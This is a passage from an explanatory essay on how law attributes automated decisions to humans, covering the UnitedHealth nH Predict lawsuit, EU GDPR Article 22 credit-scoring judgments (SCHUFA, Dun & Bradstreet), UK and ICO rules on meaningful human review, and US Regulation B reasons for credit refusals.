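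People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially if a doctor or relative helps them, so 90% may well be too high for denials in general. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or go home because they cannot risk the bill. Nobody can correct for this without reviewing a sample of unchallenged denials.

High reversal rates are common across Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that in 2023 its insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests, that patients or providers appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover insurers across the market, whatever software they use, so a high reversal rate alone is weak evidence about nH Predict. The plaintiffs' lawyers also cite a figure of over 80%. UnitedHealth has answered that the allegation appears to concern market-wide data, and it denies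 that the allegation is true of its own prior authorisation refusals.

A successful appeal also does not necessarily show that the tool's prediction was wrong, because the reviewer decides whether the patient still qualifies for care and does not check the predicted number of days. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would not work either if the insurer had been ending stays to match the predictions. If staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, the tool would look extremely accurate even if its predictions were bad.

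### What Medicare requires

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only as an inpatient there. Medicare Advantage plans must apply the same test. The test depends on what the patient needs now, so a predicted length of stay cannot show whether the patient meets it.

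CMS tightened its rules in April 2023, effective 2024. An insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying the rules to algorithms, with an example almost identical to the situation in this lawsuit. An insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but it may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition before issuing the termination notice.

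The 2023 rule and the guidance are clear about how insurers must make the decision, but much less clear about what they must record. Neither tells insurers to keep the prediction in the patient's file or to note whether the reviewer saw it. Medicare Advantage contracts include a general duty to keep records for ten years so that the government can inspect them. That duty may cover an nH Predict report, but an insurer that says no decision relied on the report can easily argue that it does not. An inspector could therefore find a physician's name and clinical notes in the file and still be unable to tell whether the patient's stay had ended on the predicted day.

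UnitedHealth seems to have kept some records. In the lawsuit, it agreed to produce "template" coverage documents, notices and nH Predict Outcome Reports, but it is unclear from the wording whether the reports are blank forms or were completed for real patients.

### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial. It denies the central allegations about nH Predict.

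Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of a proposed national class. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the questions they raised, such as whether a patient was entitled to more care. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. Humana, another large Medicare insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

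These claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised, in the documents that set out each member's coverage, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Tunheim reasoned that a court could determine whether the company kept this promise without deciding whether any member needed more nursing care. The remaining dispute is therefore almost entirely about who or what made the decisions.

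Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director, but UnitedHealth's wording is looser. Care coordinators are presumably "clinical services staff", so the company could argue that it kept its promise even if a coordinator had effectively decided the case before a doctor saw it. The plaintiffs answer that the staff were not exercising clinical judgement, because the company required them to follow the tool. To prove that, the plaintiffs need evidence about how the staff worked.

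The plaintiffs' theory of damages also depends on the promise. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a form of review that they did not get. On this theory, a member could have lost money even if a careful doctor would have ended coverage on the same day.

### The discovery order of 9 March 2026

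UnitedHealth at first produced only the administrative records of the named plaintiffs, the patients who had brought the case. It later identified the medical directors who had reviewed their claims. These doctors were the decision-makers of record, but their names did not establish whether they would have decided differently without the prediction. In their motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers list how long UnitedHealth covered most of the stays before ending coverage, from about 8 days to about 19. The list does not compare these with the lengths nH Predict had predicted, which would be the most useful comparison.

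They asked instead for documents about the system, including how naviHealth trained, assessed and disciplined its staff, and who supervised the tool. UnitedHealth called this a fishing expedition. It had earlier proposed starting with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case that way in September 2025. By February 2026, the company had produced more than 5,500 documents, or nearly 55,000 pages, and the two sides still disputed seven categories. Elkins ruled on them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

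| Category | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies and procedures | Policies and training material for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and all papers discussing or analysing nH Predict | The same policies for facilities where naviHealth does not use the tool, and papers on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| B. Development and use | Papers on how the tool works, its goals and whether its makers designed it to supplant doctors, with the developers' names | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
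| C. Purchase of naviHealth, and finances | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims and on the savings expected | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| D. Investigations | Papers on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Performance, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors in post-acute care | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
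| F. Oversight | The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| G. Staff involved in ending coverage | Names and contact details of those involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class | The names for every member, which UnitedHealth said would run to thousands of employees |

The sample of 300 comes from Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

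Category E matters most for the alleged staff target. If naviHealth scored coordinators on how closely their patients' stays matched the predictions, these records should show it. Elkins also accepted that documents from before July 2019 could be circumstantial evidence, since they would show what changed in training, incentives and denials once UnitedHealth started using the tool.

The refusal of the source code and data prevents an outside expert from rerunning nH Predict for a particular patient or testing how good its predictions were. But the contract claim depends on whether staff followed the predictions, and the saved outputs, the dates on which coverage ended and the staff's instructions would be more useful for showing that. The refusal in category A may do more harm to the plaintiffs' case, because facilities where naviHealth reviewed care without nH Predict could have served as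 a comparison group. A similar change in practice there would have suggested that the tool was not responsible. Elkins refused that request because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the policies it covered were relevant.

To get even this far, the plaintiffs needed information that an ordinary patient would not have. When they asked about a "Responsible AI Board", UnitedHealth first replied that no such body existed, then acknowledged that it did, under the name Artificial Intelligence Review Board. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the company also named four people who trained its medical directors, later six, and confirmed two more only after the lawyers had found them themselves.

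### The case by December 2026

UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of 30 March for producing the documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* quotes the company's explanation that some of the records went back nearly nine years. UnitedHealth then asked for a further short extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

In August the company asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that it should have raised this much earlier. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September without deciding whether it would succeed. She also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates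 for the later stages.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The September ruling may change both dates. Estates now stand in for five of the eight patients, including William Hull, whose executors replaced him during the summer. Those five can no longer describe their condition on the day their coverage ended, so the court will have to rely on their medical records and on what relatives and staff remember.

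## Credit scores in Europe and the rule on solely automated decisions

The surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on what the company promised its members about who would decide. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a company has promised anything. It restricts significant decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. A company can stay outside the rule by having a person decide, but it usually also writes the record of who decided. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled in two cases where one company produced a credit score and another acted on it.

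### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

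The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. The company must also disclose that it decides this way and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

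Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement had to be meaningful, "not a token review". On that reading, a decision stays within Article 22 when a person signs whatever the model recommends, but it is difficult to find out that the person did so.

### The incentive to record a human decision

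Critics of such rules worry that they reward companies for adding a signature. The argument runs as follows:

1. The prohibition and the rights that go with it cover only solely automated decisions.
2. A decision with meaningful human involvement is not solely automated.
3. Complying with Article 22 costs money, and breaching it can cost far more.
4. As in Cigna's case, a signature costs less than a real review, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart from the record.

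If all of this is true, a company has a reason to put a person's name on decisions that a model has in effect made.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also lists a breach of the duty to inform people about how a company uses their data. Uber said it would appeal. Another company could respond to the fine by hiring careful reviewers, or by having someone approve the system's decisions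 without examining them.

The claim about outsiders is the easiest to dispute, because a regulator can demand logs and interview staff. A false record is therefore a risky defence for a company that expects an investigation, but most refusals never reach a regulator.

The best evidence on how institutions behave comes from recruitment. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers that used software to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on the best scores and were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates'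 answers.

These employers misclassified their decisions in the direction the argument predicts, but this does not show that they did so to avoid the law. They may have believed that a click was enough, and the wish to save time would also explain the managers' behaviour. Some organisations are also open about automation. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

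There is less evidence about lending. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites 2024 Bank of England figures showing that about 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making. Only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The ICO notes more generally that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which it takes to mean that the systems keep some human involvement. Its findings on recruitment give it reason to doubt how much of that involvement is meaningful.

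### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gives banks and other clients scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman identified in the court papers as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong.

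SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender was not a party to the case and the judgment does not record its view, so the claim that the lender made the decision came from SCHUFA.

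After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave her without an explanation from anyone. If the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to her. The lender might have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

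The Court's answer in December 2023, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was that it can. The judges considered the three conditions in Article 22 in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring met this condition, since software produced the score from personal data.
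- **It must significantly affect the person.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It said that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation for a decision.

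This affects the incentive because it changes where a court looks for human involvement. A loan officer's signature is evidence of that involvement if the decision happens at the bank, but if it happens at the bureau, the officer signs after the decision has been made, and nobody at SCHUFA considered OQ's application. The bank can take the score outside the rule only by relying on it less. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the bureau as well as the lender.

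SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions to the rule. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German statute on credit scoring could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

### What "draws strongly" leaves to be proved

The Court of Justice took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not itself investigate how banks use SCHUFA scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. In another case, somebody would have to prove the same fact, and the judgment does not set a percentage or list the evidence that would be enough.

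The share of low-scoring applicants whom a lender refuses can overstate how much the lender relies on the score, because it measures only how often the lender's decisions agree with the score. SCHUFA's score reflects facts about people's finances, and the lender may have other evidence of the same facts. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 970 of them. If their income and existing debts alone would have led the bank to refuse 900 of the 970, the score made the difference for only 70.

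It is unclear whether this difference would matter to a court. The Court wrote that a low score "leads" to refusal, which suggests a cause, and a bank cannot draw on a score that it ignores. But the Court also accepted a general finding about outcomes without asking what the bank would have done without the score. A claimant could probably argue from the refusal rate alone, and the bureau would then try to show that lenders had reached the same results without relying on the score.

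Either side would need the lender's records. A written credit policy might show that the lender automatically refuses applicants who score below a certain level, which would settle the matter. Without such a policy, the scores and outcomes for many applications would show the refusal rate. Audit logs might show whether officers opened the rest of the file, and notes made before they saw the score would show their unaided judgement. Neither OQ nor SCHUFA, whose duties depend on the answer, would normally have any of these records.

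The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. To know its legal position, a bureau would have to ask its clients how they treat its scores. Clients may not want to answer, particularly if they have told their own customers that a person decides.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation a person can demand

In the Court's second case, an Austrian operator refused a woman known as CK a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the company replied that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

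Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and the information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit. Yet according to the assessment the operator received, she could not afford €10 a month. The administrative court in Vienna saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. CK may have received an explanation of a different calculation from the one that led the operator to refuse her a contract.

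An expert working for the Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough on its own, and nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the process is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have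 changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might, for instance, say whether CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for longer.

Companies also cannot decide for themselves whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

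The words "actually applied" affect which records a company needs to keep. To explain CK's result, Dun & Bradstreet needs the score it sent to the operator, the data it used and the version of the model running that day. A company that has kept only model documentation can explain only how its scores usually work, which is roughly the explanation CK got.

Even a perfect explanation of this kind would show CK only what might have changed her score. She would not learn whether anyone at the phone company considered her application or would have accepted her without the score. The right to an explanation is also clearest for people who can show that Article 22 applies. US lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model decided, and the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that does not depend on the decision being solely automated.

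### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, which has been read as a prohibition, as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. Under the new wording, companies could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. They would therefore risk less by admitting that a model decided. Rijo's account from October 2026 still presents the original article and its three exceptions as the law, so the change had apparently not taken effect by then. It is unclear when, or whether, the EU's legislators will adopt it.

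The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further by replacing Article 22 with four new articles in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

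Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Companies may now make significant decisions this way in most cases, although stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

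This weakens the incentive to invent a human decision-maker, because a British lender can openly let a model decide. Some incentive remains, since the safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to close this loophole, or to declare that a person's signature counts as meaningful involvement.

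### What evidence of involvement the ICO expects

The Act does not say what a company must record to show that a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO asks whether someone could influence the decision before it took effect and had the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". It had already written in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and not routinely apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system. A staff target like the one alleged at naviHealth would count heavily against a company on this point.

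The recruitment report shows more practically what the regulator looks for. In an example it accepts, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides. In an example it rejects, a manager who has been trained to review everybody studies the candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before turning them down. The reviewer has the authority and the information in both cases, so a job description or a training certificate would not distinguish them, but a log of which answers the reviewer opened, and for how long, might.

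The ICO applies the test to each candidate separately. In the same hiring process, a manager can be meaningfully involved in hiring one candidate but not in rejecting another, which makes only the rejection a solely automated decision. The ICO also does not count people who helped design the scoring system as involved, because they finished their work long before the decision. Hirsch's defence of Cigna, that a refusal belongs to the doctor who helped write the coverage policy, would fail this test.

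The ICO has not finalised its position. On 31 March it published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft contains a non-exhaustive list of criteria for meaningful review. In mid-November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

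The ICO has turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said on 8 October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. His statement makes clear who must answer for what an agent does with personal data, but not what caused a particular result. The ICO also asked for evidence by 20 November on six themes, including logging and which organisation is legally in control of the data (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

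### Three reviewers

If a bank buys credit scores from a bureau and has a reviewer sign every loan decision, how the rules apply depends on what the reviewer sees and does.

**The reviewer sees only the score.** They may have full authority to depart from it but have no information on which to do so. The bank draws strongly on the score because it draws on nothing else, so the SCHUFA judgment should apply. The review is also unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement in the UK, since the reviewer has nothing to weigh against the score. A reviewer who telephones applicants or asks for their payslips would be in a different position. The design of the review screen and the audit log should make it fairly easy to prove which of these happened.

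**The reviewer sees the whole file but never departs from the score.** This case is harder to judge because a careful reviewer might agree with a good score every time. A short run of agreement is weak evidence that the reviewer is following the score. If someone working without the score would disagree with it in 3% of cases, independently from one case to the next, the chance of no disagreement in 50 cases is 0.97^50, or about 22%. Over 500 cases, the chance is about one in four million, so either the reviewer is following the score or it almost perfectly matches what the reviewer would have decided anyway.

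The ICO's sensible 2019 position is that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Constant agreement is a reason to ask for better evidence, such as a provisional decision the reviewer recorded before seeing the score. The SCHUFA test may be harsher. If every low score ends in refusal, a court might find that the bank draws strongly on the score even though the reviewer reads each file carefully.

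**The reviewer departs from the score in 5% of cases.** This rate shows that the reviewer can disagree with the score and sometimes does. Whether that helps the people the bank refuses depends on which scores the reviewer overrides. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 with scores below its threshold and 800 with acceptable scores, and the reviewer departs from the score in 50 of them.

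| Where the 50 overrides fall | Low-scoring applicants refused | Refusal rate for low scores |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 800 acceptable scores | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| In proportion to the number of applications | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| All among the 200 low scores | 150 of 200 | 75% |

If all the overrides are refusals of people with acceptable scores, a low score still always leads to refusal, and the 5% does not help the applicants whom Article 22 is most obviously meant to protect. If the overrides are spread evenly, 95% of applicants with low scores are refused, which a court could well regard as "almost all cases". The overrides must be concentrated among the low scores for the bank to have a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the score.

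Even then, a refused applicant cannot tell from the overall override rate whether the reviewer considered their file. A bank could also set its reviewers a quota of overrides, which they might meet by picking cases at random. The reasons reviewers record for departing from a score, or for deciding not to, would be much better evidence than the rate.

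## Loan files and the reasons given for refusal

A US lender that refuses credit must be ready to explain why, whether a model, a person or both decided. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. The official commentary on Regulation B covers refusals based on both a credit score and a human assessment. Of the cases so far, this is the closest to a legal rule for attributing a joint decision.

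### One refused application

Dana Reed, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a $12,000 personal loan. The bank's scorecard, a statistical model that awards points for facts about an applicant, gives her 184 points, below the cut-off of 200. The software recommends refusal and passes the application to an underwriter, L. Chen. Chen checks Reed's payslips, works out that payments on her existing debts take 46% of her income, and refuses the loan.

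The bank now has four kinds of paper that bear on the refusal.

| Paper | What it contains | Does Reed get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of refusal | The date, Reed's name and address, the loan she asked for, the refusal, the main reasons and the bank's name | Yes |
| Underwriter's entry | "Score 184. Debt payments 46% of income. Declined. L. Chen" | No |
| Score record | The 184 points, how they break down, the cut-off and the version of the scorecard | No |
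| Model documentation | The scorecard's purpose, data and test results, and nothing about Reed | No |

The bank based its notice on a sample form in Regulation B. CustomsMobile reproduces the form's opening fields. The form has no line for the underwriter's name or the recommendation from the lender's own model, although an algorithm can be named in some trading reports. As far as Reed can tell, the bank refused her, and only someone with access to the internal file would find Chen's name.

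Chen's entry mentions the score, so this file is better than the one J. Smith left at the health insurer. But Chen would have written the same entry after deciding on income alone, or after seeing the low score and looking for something to support it.

### How a lender must choose its reasons

The bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify Reed. It can give its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has a right to them. The rule, as quoted by BankersOnline, requires the reasons to be specific. The bank cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

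The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it could cite "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently.

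Regulation B sorts lenders' methods of evaluating applicants into credit scoring systems and judgmental systems. A credit scoring system must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which roughly means that somebody built it from data on past borrowers and checked that it works. Any other method is judgmental. If a score led to the refusal, the lender must give reasons that were factors in the score, and may not leave out a main one even if it would puzzle the applicant. The reasons for a refusal based on a person's judgement must be things in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed.

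Finding the main factors in a score takes some arithmetic. The commentary accepts two methods, and any other that gives similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the reasons. These are invented figures for Reed:

| Factor | Reed's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
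|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit card limits | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Payment history | 52 | 60 | 8 | 75 | 23 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 28 | 31 | 3 | 33 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 38 | 40 | 2 | 44 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 36 | 26 | None | 30 | None |

Under the first method, her main problem is how much of her card limits she uses, and under the second it is her payment history. If the bank gave three reasons, the third would be recent enquiries under one method and length of credit history under the other, and either notice would be lawful.

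Neither method shows what would have got Reed the loan. The first method ranks card use as the top reason for her refusal, but even with the average card-use score of applicants who narrowly passed, she would have had 199 points, one short of the cut-off.

The calculation is exact for a scorecard that adds up points. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has no separate points to compare and has to estimate how much each factor mattered.

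### When the score and the underwriter both count

The commentary's rule for combined systems is that the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. It gives three examples.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The lender scored the application and refused it as a result | The factors in the score |
| The application passed the score, and a person then refused it | The factors the person reviewed, even if the score also used them |
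| The score fell in a grey band that meant neither approval nor refusal, and a person then refused the application | Both |

The same approach applies if the human assessment comes first. This is an interpretation of the regulation, but ECOA protects lenders that follow it in good faith, so they have good reason to treat it as binding.

The rule is practical because it depends on the stage at which the application failed. A lender's system usually records that stage, so nobody has to work out what Chen was thinking. The rule also stops a bank from presenting a refusal by score as a personal assessment, or the reverse.

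Reed's case does not quite match any of the three examples. She failed the score, but that did not end her application, and an underwriter then refused it. The closest example depends on what the bank allows its underwriters to do.

Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse everyone who scores below 200 unless the underwriter finds grounds for an exception, and Chen found none. The score then led to the refusal, so the reasons given should be the applicant's card use and payment history. The applicant's debt payments explain at most why Chen did not make an exception.

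If the policy instead leaves every decision to the underwriter and treats the score as one piece of information, a score of 184 has the same status as a score in the grey band. The reasons should then come from both components, and the notice should include the 46%.

Chen might also refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income, whatever their score. Reed would then have failed both components, and either failure would have been enough to refuse her. The commentary refers to "the component" she failed, as if there could be only one. The most sensible reading is probably that the bank should give reasons from both, since each set describes something it actually considered or scored.

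A cautious bank would therefore list card use, payment history and debt payments in most of these situations, and Reed would get the same notice whether Chen had followed the score, weighed it or ignored it. The bank has to attribute the refusal correctly to write the notice, but it does not have to tell Reed which reasons came from the score and which from Chen.

The rule is weakest where the score affects the underwriter's judgement. Suppose Reed had scored 203, a bare pass, and Chen, made wary by the narrow margin, had refused her over debts that would not have mattered at 260. Under the commentary, this refusal counts as entirely human. The reasons given must be things Chen reviewed, and although Chen reviewed the score, "low score" is not an acceptable reason. The bank could comply fully with the rule without mentioning the model's contribution.

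The rule also relies on the bank's own account of its process. Whether a low score in itself leads to refusal is close to the central question in the SCHUFA case. The evidence is again in the lender's credit policy and its figures on past decisions.

### The rule and the guidance in late 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change these provisions. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. They removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the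 National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

On 12 May 2025, however, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on applying the notice rules to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One, from 2022, concerned refusals based on complex algorithms. The other, CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders' use of the sample forms and explained that the notices help people correct mistakes and help expose discrimination. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the circular was quoting a regulation and commentary that remain in force. A trade column, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), attributes to the bureau the similar position that machine-learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. It is unclear whether this is new guidance or a restatement of the old.

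Colorado will require more of banks from 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They will have to clearly disclose that they used AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes. Reed would then learn that the bank had used a model and could check the data it used about her, but she still could not tell whether Chen had followed the model.

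Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the notices they sent for 25 months after notifying a consumer, and generally for 12 months for business credit. The duty also covers incomplete applications, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Reed's score and Chen's calculation should count as information used to evaluate her. An audit log showing when Chen opened the application probably does not, since nobody used it to make a decision.

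Under ECOA, an applicant generally has five years to sue, but a bank that has had no notice of a dispute may lawfully destroy the file almost three years before that deadline.

### Model risk guidance and the single loan

Bank supervisors have had guidance on models for much longer than most other regulators, and one might expect it to cover the model's part in a decision like Reed's. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the best-known version, SR 11-7 from 2011, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

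The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models, including from decisions based on their output. It advises banks to test a model before using it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, monitor it and keep an inventory. A bank that did all this for Reed's scorecard would know how well the scorecard predicts default in general, but not whether it changed Chen's mind.

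This follows from the purpose of the guidance, which is to protect the bank. When a scorecard approves too many bad borrowers, the bank loses money and sees the problem as they default. If the scorecard wrongly rejects Reed, the bank loses the profit on one small loan and never learns of the mistake, because it cannot observe whether Reed would have repaid. Comparing predictions with outcomes therefore misses most of the people the model helped to refuse.

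The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and its definition of a model does not cover simple fixed rules. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the change from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

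The 2011 guidance came closer to addressing joint decisions than the new text, because it covered overrides and the new text does not mention them. According to the copy published by the FDIC (2024), another of the three agencies, banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and "track and analyze override performance".

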